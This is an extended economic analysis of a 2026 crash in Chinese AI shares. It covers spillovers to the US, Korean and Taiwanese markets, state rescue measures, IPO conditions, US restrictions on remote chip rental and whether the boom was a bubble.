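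But investors who bought the STAR 50 in June had lost 47% by 26 November, despite the rescue's two months of heavy buying. A late rescue that leaves people with most of their losses should encourage much less recklessness than one that puts a firm floor under prices. Tao Chuan, chief economist at Guolian Minsheng Securities, argued in Yicai Global that the state should step in when a market stops functioning and otherwise let prices respond to changing conditions.

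The state must also decide whether to sell the shares it bought or keep them. The Bank of Japan bought share ETFs for more than a decade, and in September 2025 it adopted a plan to sell them over more than a century. China's national team has sold much faster, but investors who know it is waiting to sell may be less willing to buy when prices recover.

The margin cut is the hardest measure to defend. The national team can buy shares from people who borrowed too much, but a lower margin requirement encourages others to borrow more, just after the government has promised to support prices. Regulators had raised the requirement in January to prevent such borrowing.

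## Did the fall spread to AI markets elsewhere?

AI shares also fell in America, Japan and South Korea in the autumn of 2026, but there is little evidence that China's crash was the cause. Chinese AI shares fell mostly alone from July to September, while American ones were rising towards a record. When American AI shares crashed in November, analysts blamed events in America, and by then the American market seems to have influenced the Chinese one more than the other way round.

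Reuters and Xinhua gave opposite accounts of which markets were affecting which. In October Reuters called China's crash an "ill omen" for world markets. A month later Xinhua wrote that swings in foreign technology shares since early October had made a "sustained impact" on Chinese ones. At its November meeting on the stock market, the State Council asked for stronger defences against external risks. Liu Yu, chief economist at Industrial Securities, expected better early warnings of trouble from abroad.

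If falling foreign markets caused China's crash, the crash is weak evidence about Chinese companies, and state share purchases can only provide temporary support until those markets recover. This explanation also suits Chinese officials, because the losses would then be someone else's fault. If China's crash spread abroad, people who own no Chinese shares have reason to worry about another crash there. A third possibility is that the same doubts about AI spending hit every market. Reuters's phrase is consistent with that too, because an omen can come before a disaster without causing it.

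### How to test the direction

A spillover is the part of a price move in one market that is caused by a move in another. To look for one, it helps to know which market moved first, how closely the two moved together, and whether the companies with the strongest links across the two markets moved most.

Time zones complicate the first test. Shanghai closes at 3 p.m. In winter New York opens seven and a half hours later and closes at 5 a.m. Beijing time. A fall in New York on Thursday can therefore affect Shanghai only on Friday, but a fall in Shanghai on Thursday can affect New York the same day. With daily percentage moves for China (*C*) and America (*A*), a simple test estimates two equations:

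*C(today) = a + b × A(yesterday)*

*A(today) = c + d × C(today)*

If *b* is 0.3, Chinese shares tend to fall an extra 0.3% after a 1% fall in New York. A large *b* and a *d* near zero would suggest that American shares affect Chinese shares more than the reverse. Both *b* and *d* can be positive without any spillover if the same news, such as news about interest rates, moves both markets.

Shanghai closes before New York opens, so Chinese shares could not react to the Nasdaq's 2.25% fall on 19 November until the next day. 每日经济新闻 contrasted that fall with the STAR 50's rise on the same date and saw a sign of Chinese resilience, but the STAR 50 had risen before the Nasdaq fell. By midday on 20 November the Shanghai Composite was down 1.57%, according to another of the newspaper's headlines.

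American news can also make shares fall in Asia first. On 4 December, Asian shares fell hours before New York opened, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets. SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain in Tokyo to a 7% loss, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

### Four markets from June to December

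| Date in 2026 | STAR 50 | Nasdaq Composite | Kospi (South Korea) | Taiex (Taiwan) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 June | – | – | – | record close |
| 26 June | −2.6% by midday | – | down more than 8% during trading | −3% during trading |
| 30 June | 2,208 (peak) | – | – | – |
| 27 July | – | – | 6,756 | – |
| Mid-August | 1,789 | – | – | below 46,000 |
| 22 September | – | – | 7,018 | – |
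| Early October | – | about 27,700 (record) | – | – |
| Late October | about 1,325 | about 26,000 | – | – |
| 5 November | – | 24,315 | – | – |
| 19 November | 1,271 | 23,879 | – | – |
| 20 November | – | 22,618 | – | – |
| 26 November | about 1,170 | closed | – | – |
| 27 November | about 1,345 | 24,130 | about 4,916 | – |
| 1 December | – | 24,800 | 5,285 | – |
| 3 December | – | – | 5,518 | – |
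| 4 December | – | 24,187 | – | – |

The Nasdaq's record is an estimate. Xinhua's Chinese service reported that the 20 November close was more than 18% below it. The Kospi's September level comes from *KOSPI loses early gains as US tech rally fails to lift market* (Park, 2026). Its 27 November level is calculated from the next day's 6.21% gain, reported in *코스피, 외인 '사자' 4거래일 연속 상승⋯'5300선' 턱밑 마감* (성, 2026).

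South Korea's sell-off came before China's crash. On 26 June the Kospi fell as much as 9%, and the exchange halted trading for 20 minutes. Zhang wrote that record borrowing by investors was amplifying the sell-offs in South Korea and Taiwan, which had unsettled investors in China and Hong Kong. If losses spread between South Korea and China that day, they spread from South Korea to China. Any effect on Chinese stocks was brief, as the STAR 50 reached its peak two trading days later.

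Chinese stocks then fell while other markets held up, so any spread of the crash was very slow during these months. ChiNext lost 28% between the end of June and 28 September. The Kospi rose 4% between 27 July and 22 September, and the Nasdaq reached its record high in early October.

The Nasdaq also began to fall in October, but it was only 6% below its record when Reuters published its analysis. By then the STAR 50 had lost 85% of the points it would lose by 26 November. More than half of ChiNext's eventual loss came before October. The fall in foreign technology shares may have made the last part of the crash worse, as Xinhua suggested, but it can't explain most of it.

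There is less evidence from Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *Taiex ends at new high as TSMC smashes closing records on AI* (2026) reported that the Taiex set a record on 22 June. The index fell along with South Korean shares four days later. In mid-October, when selling had spread across the mainland market, Taiwanese shares rose on the 14th and fell on the 19th. Late buying of TSMC, the chip manufacturer that dominates the index, limited that day's losses, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares end lower but fall limited as tech stocks rally late* (2026).

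### What happened in November

The biggest American falls began two days after the midterm elections. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the market rallied on 4 November and lost $3 trillion the next day. That is about six times what the STAR 50's companies had lost in almost four months. The Nasdaq fell 5.5%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026) attributed the selling to fears that Democratic victories would bring tighter limits on building data centres.

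Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia the next week. The Nasdaq fell a further 2.5% on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026). On 20 November the index lost 5.28% and Nvidia lost about 14%. One strategist thought investors expected slower data-centre construction, scarcer finance and weaker profit growth. Another, Dan Ives, blamed the strong dollar, the prospect of higher interest rates, and the money that Anthropic's share offering had drawn out of the market.

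None of these explanations involves Chinese share prices. This is only moderate evidence that China's fall was not the cause, because people often explain a fall after the fact with whatever is in the news. But the timing supports the same conclusion, since the market would hardly have risen so strongly on 4 November if China had frightened investors.

The American falls did reach Asia:

| Wall Street | Next trading day in Asia |
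| --- | --- |
| 5 November: Nasdaq −5.5%, Philadelphia chip index down more than 12% | Japan's Nikkei down more than 6% during trading, Shanghai Composite −1.1% |
| 19 November: Nasdaq −2.25% | Samsung and SK Hynix down more than 6% during trading, Shanghai Composite −1.57% by midday |
| 24 November: AI shares fall | STAR 50 −2.9% in early trading, ChiNext −4.19% at the close |

The third row is the weakest evidence. *China stocks fall as Wall Street losses revive trade tension concerns* (2026), ChinaTechNews's summary of a Reuters report, also mentions worries about new American tariffs, which would hurt Chinese shares directly.

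International Business Times' *Shanghai Composite Falls 1.1% as Global AI Rout Hits China Tech* (2026) attributed the small mainland loss on 6 November to government support. Support probably helped, but the broad Shanghai Composite would have fallen less than AI shares even without it.

A rise in American-listed Chinese shares on 5 November is also weaker evidence of resilience than it seems. 每日经济新闻 reported that an index of these shares rose 0.43% that day, and credited China's steady technology policy. The companies it named, such as Alibaba, JD.com and NetEase, sell goods, games and online services. They had mostly missed the hardware boom, so investors had less reason to sell their shares when chip stocks crashed.

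On 26 November Chinese indexes touched new lows for the year while the Kospi began six straight days of gains, so foreign markets do little to explain the Chinese selling that day. The next day's rebound also had mostly domestic causes, since most of the STAR 50's 15% gain followed the State Council's announcement. New York opened hours later, and the Nasdaq rose 2.31%. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) attributed this to investors returning from Thanksgiving to buy cheaper AI shares. Even so, the Nasdaq was heading for its worst November since 2008.

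### Foreign funds

A fund that loses money in China may have to sell American or Korean shares to pay investors who want their money back, so a crash could spread even between companies that do no business with each other.

Foreign investors' losses and withdrawals seem too small to explain the November falls. Foreigners held about 4 trillion yuan of A-shares at the record, or roughly $600 billion. If those shares fell 20%, their owners lost $120 billion, about 4% of what Wall Street lost on 5 November. The reported outflow of 90 billion yuan in the third quarter was about $13 billion. Funds that leave China can also move their money into other markets, which would push up prices there.

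HSBC found that Asia funds still held more Chinese shares than their benchmarks in late October. That could force them to sell elsewhere if prices fell again, but Reuters, which cited the finding, reported no such sales.

Foreigners were buying Korean shares again by early December. Lee (2026) reported in *KOSPI rises for 6th day to hit 5,500* that they bought a net 739.5 billion won (about $560 million) on December 3, their fifth straight day of buying.

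### Memory chips and optical modules

The memory-chip maker CXMT competes with South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Its share offering could fund an expansion that might eventually lower memory prices. If investors feared this, Korean chip shares should have fallen when CXMT started trading on 27 July.

*KOSPI ends slightly higher after intraday swings* (Lee, 2026) reports volatile trading in South Korea that day. Foreigners sold a net 2.89 trillion won of Korean shares, and the Kospi fell about 2% before closing up almost 1%. This is weak evidence of any lasting harm. The effect of China's fall is also hard to isolate, because news of an Nvidia investment in the Korean internet company Naver came at about the same time.

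A slump in Chinese demand could also hurt Korean chipmakers, but there was no sign of one. South Korea's exports doubled from a year earlier to a record of more than $121.6 billion in November, led by chips (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment*). As in China, shares fell steeply while business was booming, with the Kospi losing 30% between 22 September and 27 November.

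Optical modules connect the two markets more directly, with the influence running from America to China. Innolight and Eoptolink, which make them, lose orders if American companies build fewer data centres. On 4 December, after the OpenAI report, their shares fell more than three times as far as those of Cambricon and SMIC, whose customers are mainly Chinese, according to figures from InfoQuest. A spillover from America should produce this pattern, but the long-running threat of a US ban could also make the module makers' shares more volatile.

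### Price competition and the DeepSeek shock

The clearest spillover from China came in January 2025 and was unrelated to falling Chinese shares. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January. It had already reported that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, used only about $5.6 million worth of rented computing. The following weekend DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free iPhone app in America.

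On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. The Nasdaq fell 3.1%. Investors also sold shares in other companies that would lose business if AI needed less computing. The chip designer Broadcom fell 17% and the power company Constellation Energy fell 21%. Apple, which was not spending heavily on AI data centres, rose 3%.

D'Silva overstates DeepSeek's achievement in writing that it had proved a lab could train a world-class model at a fraction of OpenAI's cost on older chips. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out research, staff and earlier experiments, and the chips were versions of a recent Nvidia design, with connections slowed to comply with American export rules.

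Nvidia's shares rebounded about 9% the next day. Its customers kept buying more chips despite the cheaper models, and its data-centre sales reached $51.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, 66% more than a year earlier.

The 2026 crash has had no comparable event. The closest was the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Chip shares fell sharply afterward, but the Nasdaq went on to set a record. Schwartz reported a worry that cheap open-weight models from China could also force American labs to lower their prices.

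OpenAI's disappointing revenue could be a result of such competition, but Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) says only that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, received a muted response. OpenAI's customers can also switch to American rivals, some of which now publish their models. Amazon, for example, unveiled an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

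### Investors' mood

China's crash could have spread just by making people elsewhere more nervous. This is the hardest channel to rule out because it doesn't require trade or money to cross a border. American investors read about the crash, and some may have sold because of it.

Investors seem to have worried mostly about American data centres and the debt that pays for them. If China had been their main concern, companies that depend on Chinese customers should have fallen most. But one of the worst falls on 5 November was in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips mainly in America and Europe. It was down 14.9% in late-morning trading, about twice as much as Nvidia, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI wipeout erases post-election rally* (2026). Qualcomm, which sells many of its chips to Chinese phone makers, fell about 12%, but it had just reported weak sales.

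### Does China show what will happen in America?

D'Silva argues that China's crash "offers a glimpse" of what happens when AI hype meets financial reality. He could be right even if the crash did not spread, because America might have the same weaknesses. D'Silva wrote on 2 November that the Nasdaq had "barely flinched". It fell 5.5% three days later, which appears to support his warning, but his argument depends on why American shares might keep falling.

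AI markets elsewhere are much cheaper relative to earnings than the STAR 50 was. If the Nasdaq 100's price-earnings ratio fell by 60%, as the STAR 50's did, it would drop from about 30 to 12, which would be very cheap for companies that are still growing. A drop to 20 seems more plausible and would cut share prices by a third if profits stayed the same.

Thirty times earnings still isn't cheap. A company at that price earns about 3.3% of its market value a year, while a ten-year US government bond paid about 5% on 4 December. Investors who buy the shares are counting on profits to grow.

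Doubts about that growth had already hurt Alphabet, Google's parent company. D'Silva reports that it lost nearly $500 billion of market value in late October, after its results raised concerns that AI spending was using up its cash. Alphabet lost about as much in a few days as all the STAR 50's companies had in almost four months, but it was worth far more to begin with and could pay for much of its investment out of advertising profits.

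### Debt and borrowed customers

At the start of 2026, Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion that year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion, mostly in data centres and their equipment. In a report hosted by Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, D'Silva puts the debts and lease commitments of big cloud companies and chipmakers at $3.7 trillion. The total includes future rent, often for many years, so the companies have borrowed less than this.

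In China, ordinary investors borrowed to buy shares, and brokers could sell those shares within days if prices fell. America's data centre loans don't force anybody to sell shares, but if the borrowers can't repay them, banks and bondholders lose money. An American crash could therefore be slower than China's and do more damage outside the stock market.

The companies that depend most on borrowing have already been among the hardest hit. On 4 December, CoreWeave's shares fell 12%, and those of Oracle, which has borrowed heavily for data centres, fell to their lowest price in more than three years. 성 reported that a few days earlier, CoreWeave's plan to raise $4.3 billion had eased worries about its finances and helped lift AI shares.

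Another concern is circular financing. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends $8 billion of it on the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $8 billion of real revenue, but no outside customer has paid for anything. If investors lose faith and stop funding the lab, that revenue disappears too.

In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia said they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. That investment could cover at most half of the purchase. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors, so these deals make demand look larger than it is, but some of the demand is real.

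### Can revenue catch up?

D'Silva's revenue figures, $64 billion a year against $600 billion needed, are out of date. OpenAI alone had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so OpenAI earned less over the whole year. But with Anthropic and the cloud companies added, the industry's annualised revenue is almost certainly well above $64 billion now.

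The $600 billion figure matches an estimate that David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia published in June 2024. Cahn started with Nvidia's expected sales of $150 billion a year. He doubled that to $300 billion because buildings, power and other equipment cost about as much as the chips. He doubled it again because the companies that use the data centres need a profit margin.

The same calculation gives a higher number today. In late 2025, Nvidia's data-centre sales were running at about $205 billion a year, which already implied that the AI industry needed about $820 billion of revenue. Even if the rest of the industry earned three times as much as OpenAI, its total revenue, including OpenAI's, would be only $200 billion.

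Cahn's method probably overstates the gap. It assumes a year's chip purchases must pay for themselves within a year, though chips last longer. It also leaves out money that companies earn from AI indirectly, for example when Meta uses it to choose better advertisements.

Growth matters more than the size of the gap in any one year, because much of the spending makes sense only if revenue keeps rising fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue more than doubled from about $20 billion at the end of 2025, but it was roughly unchanged in the two months to the end of November 2026 and nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target. Two flat months don't prove that growth has ended, but they help explain why investors reacted so strongly.

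### The fibre-optic boom

D'Silva's last comparison is with the 1990s, when telecom companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use. In 1996 a new technique called wavelength division multiplexing let one fibre carry 16 streams of data instead of one. This made the internet cheaper, but traffic then had to grow 16-fold to fill the existing fibres.

If internet traffic doubles every year, it takes four years to grow sixteenfold. Telecom executives often repeated a claim that it was doubling every 100 days, which would shorten that to 400 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko later showed that it had been doubling about once a year. By then companies had borrowed huge sums to lay more cable. Several of them, including WorldCom and Global Crossing, went bankrupt, and the Nasdaq lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

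As in the fibre boom of the 1990s, AI companies are borrowing to build for demand that they expect to grow very fast, and every improvement in efficiency, such as DeepSeek's, raises the amount of use needed to keep the equipment busy. But most of the new fibre sat unused, whereas in 2026 memory was scarce and some AI labs could not get enough computing power. If demand falls short later, AI companies will be left with less useful equipment, because an AI chip may be out of date in five years, while the fibre was still useful when YouTube and Netflix needed it a decade later.

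## What does the crash mean for China's AI development?

The crash made it harder for Chinese AI companies to raise money by selling shares, but American restrictions probably did more to slow the development of Chinese models. When the lab Zhipu missed a planned release in November 2026, people familiar with the matter blamed American measures and did not mention money. Lower share prices could do more damage later, especially to companies that make chips and robots.

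### How a lower share price reaches a lab

A lower share price affects a company mainly when it sells new shares. Suppose a chip designer worth 100 billion yuan needs 10 billion to develop its next chip. If it raises the money by selling new shares, the buyers will own about 9% of the company. If its value first drops to 50 billion, they will own about 17%. The existing owners may then prefer to raise less and develop fewer chips.

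The fall in share prices affects start-ups through their investors, who usually value a private company by comparing it with similar listed ones and hope to sell their shares after it lists. Some can demand their money back if it doesn't list. TMTPost's *港股IPO大撤单* describes the terms at Yinjia, an electronics company that applied to list in Hong Kong on 27 September. If Yinjia hasn't listed within 24 months, its investors regain several rights, including the right to have the company buy back their shares. A long freeze in listings could therefore take cash out of young companies when they have little chance of replacing it.

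AI companies also pay many employees partly in shares or options. An employee with an option to buy a share for 100 yuan can make a profit of 50 yuan when the share trades at 150. If the price falls 40% to 90 yuan, the employee would have to pay more than the share is worth to use the option. The company may then have to offer higher salaries to keep its researchers.

### New listings before and after June

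The biggest offerings of the year came after the market peaked. Companies raised 119 billion yuan in mainland offerings between the start of July and 26 August, according to Bloomberg data reported in *中 기술기업 IPO 쏟아지는데…상장 후 주가는 '뚝'* (정, 2026). The memory-chip maker CXMT and the robot maker Unitree accounted for more than 60% of that. The year's total by then was just over $30 billion, so companies had raised only about $12 billion in the first half. By mid-October the total had reached $37 billion, the most in three years, according to Free Press Journal. Technology companies had raised more than a third of it.

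CXMT and Unitree had applied during the boom, so their success says little about companies that applied later. Yicai Global's *China’s IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny* has figures for earlier stages of the process on the three mainland exchanges:

| Applications to list on the mainland | January to June 2026 | July to early November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New applications accepted | 242 | 6 |
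| Applications reviewed | 103 | 40 |
| Applications that passed review | 99 | 39 |
| Applications terminated | 32 | 43 |

The drop from 242 to 6 exaggerates the change, because companies usually rush to apply in June, before their accounts for the previous year go out of date. The number of reviews is a better guide, and it fell from about 17 a month to about 10. Nearly every company reviewed still passed, so the exchanges were mostly slowing the queue, as regulators had done in the falling market of 2023.

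The terminated listing applications are more worrying for AI because many of them came from chip companies. The finance professor Tian Lihui told Yicai Global that some applicants' results had worsened until they no longer met the listing requirements. Tian also mentioned excess inventory, uncertain supplies and difficulty agreeing on a price with investors, but only the pricing difficulty has much to do with the crash.

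Hong Hao, chief investment officer of Lotus Asset Management in Hong Kong, told Reuters in late October that the crash would stop many companies from listing. Hong Kong's listing figures give this view some support. TMTPost reported that the city had 141 first-time applications in the first quarter of 2026 but none between 30 September and 9 November. Some of the pause was probably seasonal, since a similar gap began on the same date in 2024, but that gap lasted 28 days and this one lasted at least 41.

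Five companies also postponed Hong Kong listings between September and early November, when they had already asked investors to buy shares or were about to. Only one of them, the industrial-robot maker Weiyi Zhizao, is clearly an AI company. The others were a financial software company, a waste-treatment company, a drug maker and a tourism company, Slender West Lake. Small investors ordered 3,064 times as many Slender West Lake shares as they were offered, but institutions didn't take all of theirs, and the offering stopped.

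Larger technology companies could still sell shares, though often at a disappointing price:

| Company | Product | Listing in 2026 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luxshare | Electronics | Hong Kong, 9 July | Raised about $3.1 billion; fell more than 9% on its first day |
| CXMT | Memory chips | Shanghai, 27 July | Raised 66.6 billion yuan; rose 466% |
| Innolight | Optical modules | Hong Kong, 30 July | Fell 5% in its debut |
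| Unitree | Robots | Shanghai, 19 August | Raised 6.1 billion yuan; halved from its peak within two weeks |
| Dongshan Precision | Circuit boards and optical modules | Hong Kong, October | Set its price 7.5% below the top of its range; fell on its first day |
| Weiyi Zhizao | Industrial robots | Hong Kong, planned for 28 October | Postponed on 25 October |

The Luxshare figures come from Chan's *Hong Kong small-cap IPOs struggle as market chases megadeals like Zhipu AI* (2026). *China's AI IPOs Fail To Lift A Slumping Stock Market* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports Innolight's first-day fall.

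Investors had become choosier but had not abandoned technology. Dongshan and Weiyi were both seeking buyers for their shares in the same week. Dongshan had 20 cornerstone investors, who promise before an offering to buy a fixed amount, and they took $680 million of shares, about half the total. Weiyi had one, who promised about $2 million. Several more technology companies, including the AI chip designer Denglin, were due to list in Hong Kong in the second week of November.

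By 30 November, eight of ten large Hong Kong offerings were trading below their issue price, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *100 लगाए, 61 बचे!* (2026). Innolight was down 39% and Luxshare 21%, while the chip designer Montage was up 44%. These losses gave buyers of earlier offerings good reason to be careful, and the next company to list will probably have to accept a lower price.

### Money from other sources

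Analysts told CNA that the downturn need not harm China's broader AI ambitions. The best argument for their view is that many of the organisations that train China's leading models don't depend on selling shares. Alibaba and Tencent can use profits from their other businesses, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, that paid for its early research. DeepSeek also bought Unitree shares in August, which a lab short of cash would be unlikely to do.

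The state's chip and AI funds were also designed to invest over many years, so they don't depend on a rising market. Bank loans are another option. In January 2025 Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years for companies in the AI supply chain. But loans suit chipmakers better than AI labs, because a bank can take a factory's buildings and machines if the borrower doesn't pay. An AI lab's main assets are its researchers, who can leave, and its models, which may be out of date within a year.

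Zhipu and MiniMax are more exposed because they lose money and have no profitable parent company. Start-ups that design chips or build robots are in a similar position.

Even Alibaba sold new shares in 2026, and by the end of November its share price had fallen 22% since the sale, Moneycontrol Hindi reported. The buyers lost money and Alibaba's AI budget was unaffected, but selling the same number of shares now would raise less. Chang's view that the crash casts a shadow over Beijing's technology ambitions is more plausible for future fundraising than for research already under way.

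### The American rule on rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries and use them over the internet. A rule meant to close this gap took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

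Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies "significant" computing power. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese lab can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

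"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same score. The rule therefore allows a little over a third of the computing power DeepSeek used for V3, and much less than a lab would want for a leading model in 2026.

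The rule adds up the computing power of data centres that work together as one, so Chinese labs could perhaps still rent smaller amounts in several unconnected places. That would work for answering users' questions, which need only a few chips each, but it would work badly for training a large model, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly.

The rule does not yet cut Chinese companies off completely. Data centres that were already providing them with significant computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one risk restrictions on future chip supplies. The government could grant some licences or change the rule, which is open for public comment until 19 January. But the rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to American-owned customers, so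 new data centres there may be harder to build for Chinese use.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, links to news that some Asian data centres were already looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand. The hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% in November, from $7.72 to $7.19. The rule could have caused this, but AI shares were also crashing in America, and doubts about AI demand could have lowered the price too.

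### What the rule could do to Moonshot

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release about every six months. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the company expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

This gives a rough idea of how much Moonshot relies on foreign data centres. If development time depended only on computing power, a gap that doubled from six months to a year would mean that Moonshot had lost half its computing power. But some of the work, such as preparing data, doesn't speed up much with more chips. If only four of the six months depend on computing power, those four months must become ten for the gap to reach a year, which would mean that Moonshot had lost 60%. Moonshot could also train a smaller model or rent more Chinese chips, which would change the estimate.

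The forecast comes from anonymous sources and describes the worst case. People at a Chinese lab may also exaggerate the damage to persuade Beijing to help or to have an excuse if the next model is late. Still, the forecast is more specific than most claims about the effect of the crash.

### Money or computing power?

Computing power is a tighter limit than money in the sense that a lab with twice as much money but no more chips could hire more people and pay them better, but couldn't train a much bigger model. It probably could if it got twice as many chips at the old price.

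Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that China had too few AI chips for the money available. Well before the crash, DeepSeek was short of advanced chips and cloud companies were charging more for AI computing.

The number of chips available to Chinese labs depends on how many Chinese factories can make and how many foreign ones Chinese companies can buy or rent, and export controls limit both. A rich lab can outbid a poor one for Huawei's latest machines, so a lack of funding might constrain Zhipu more than Alibaba. But for China as a whole, such bidding mostly moves the same chips from one lab to another.

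The crash could affect other parts of the industry differently. Robot makers need fewer advanced chips than AI labs do, but those without profits depend on outside funding. Chip makers need large sums for new factories and products, so several years of poor fundraising could leave China with fewer chips of its own. The crash would then worsen the shortage of computing power, but probably not before the late 2020s. In late August, Yangtze Memory was still preparing an offering of about 33 billion yuan, 정 reported.

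American labs have also been making it harder to copy their models' abilities through distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one. Distillation can save a lab a lot of research and computing. As it becomes more difficult, Chinese labs need more of their own computing power, just as the US government is trying to reduce it. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* attributes the "dire future" to this combination.

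### Chinese models in late 2026

The best Chinese models were some months behind the American leaders at the end of 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to nine months. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

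Chinese models do better on popularity. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies, they processed 119.1 trillion tokens in the week of 9 to 15 November, according to Xinhua's *China's AI reality goes beyond market volatility* (2026). They had led for 29 weeks in a row, so their lead began in late April, before shares peaked, and lasted through the crash. But many OpenRouter users choose a model largely for its price, and the figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from American labs. The figures show that Chinese models are useful and cheap, but not that they are the best.

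Xinhua also argues that the West would hardly try to contain China's AI industry if it were merely a speculative bubble. But a chip can be important enough for America to restrict even if its maker's shares are far too expensive. The article is more convincing when it admits that China is well behind in advanced chips and computing infrastructure, since a state news agency has little reason to invent that weakness.

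It is too early to tell whether the crash has slowed model releases. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, just after shares began to fall, and on its usual schedule its next major model isn't due until January 2027.

Zhipu is the clearest case of a delay. It planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person told the reporters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason it didn't, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also lists DeepSeek among the labs with stalled models but doesn't name a model or give a date.

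On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4 instead. It is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Zhipu says a new design lets it perform as well as models about three or four times its size. Improving an existing model is a sensible response to a shortage of chips, though it would also suit a company trying to save money.

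## Was it a bubble, and has it burst?

The STAR 50 was in a bubble by some definitions but possibly not by others. Its price at the end of June 2026 made sense only if profits kept growing very fast for about a decade, and shares changed hands so quickly that many buyers probably gave little thought to profits that far ahead. The later fall was deep enough to meet the definition of a crash used in a leading study of stock market booms. But a bubble has burst for good only if prices stay below their old high for years, and by early December only five months had passed.

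### Three meanings of "bubble"

One meaning of "bubble" is overpricing, when a share costs more than the future profits investors can reasonably expect from it, after allowing for risk and the time it takes to earn them. If a share is worth 100 yuan on this basis and sells for 130, the extra 30 yuan is the bubble. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits prices into the same two parts.

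In a resale bubble, people pay too much for a share because they hope to sell it to someone who will pay even more. Suppose they pay 30 yuan more than its future dividends justify. That premium is worth paying only if it grows. An investor who wants a return of 8% a year must expect it to reach 32.40 yuan in a year. With a 20% chance that it will vanish by then, it has to reach 40.50 yuan if it survives, a rise of 35%. Such a bubble therefore tends to grow much faster than profits until it collapses.

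The third meaning comes from the American economist Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel Prize in 2013. He defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline".

The three don't always occur together. Someone who overestimates Cambricon's future profits will overpay, even if they don't plan to sell for 20 years. And a reasonably priced share can still crash if the government bans the company's main product.

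### Fama's objection

Fama doubts that bubbles exist in this last sense, because people identify them only after prices have crashed and forget the booms that didn't end badly. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) gives the example of American health-care shares, which more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by over 65% a year for three more years. Anyone who had called that a bubble in 1978 and sold would have missed a more than fourfold gain. Fama would accept the word only if someone could systematically predict the end of a boom.

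Some Chinese fund managers did warn of a crash beforehand. On 29 June, the day before the STAR 50's highest close, TechCentral.ie's *Chinese hedge funds warn of ‘super bubble’ in the AI sector* (2026) reported that Wealspring expected an imminent crash. Its head, Yang Dong, is known for predicting the 2007 market peak. Another fund manager, Banxia, thought that slowing revenue growth at the American lab Anthropic had already provided the trigger. Hedgeweek's *Chinese hedge funds warn AI rally has entered super bubble territory* reports that Wealspring thought many AI infrastructure companies were priced for aggressive growth but had no lasting advantage over their competitors.

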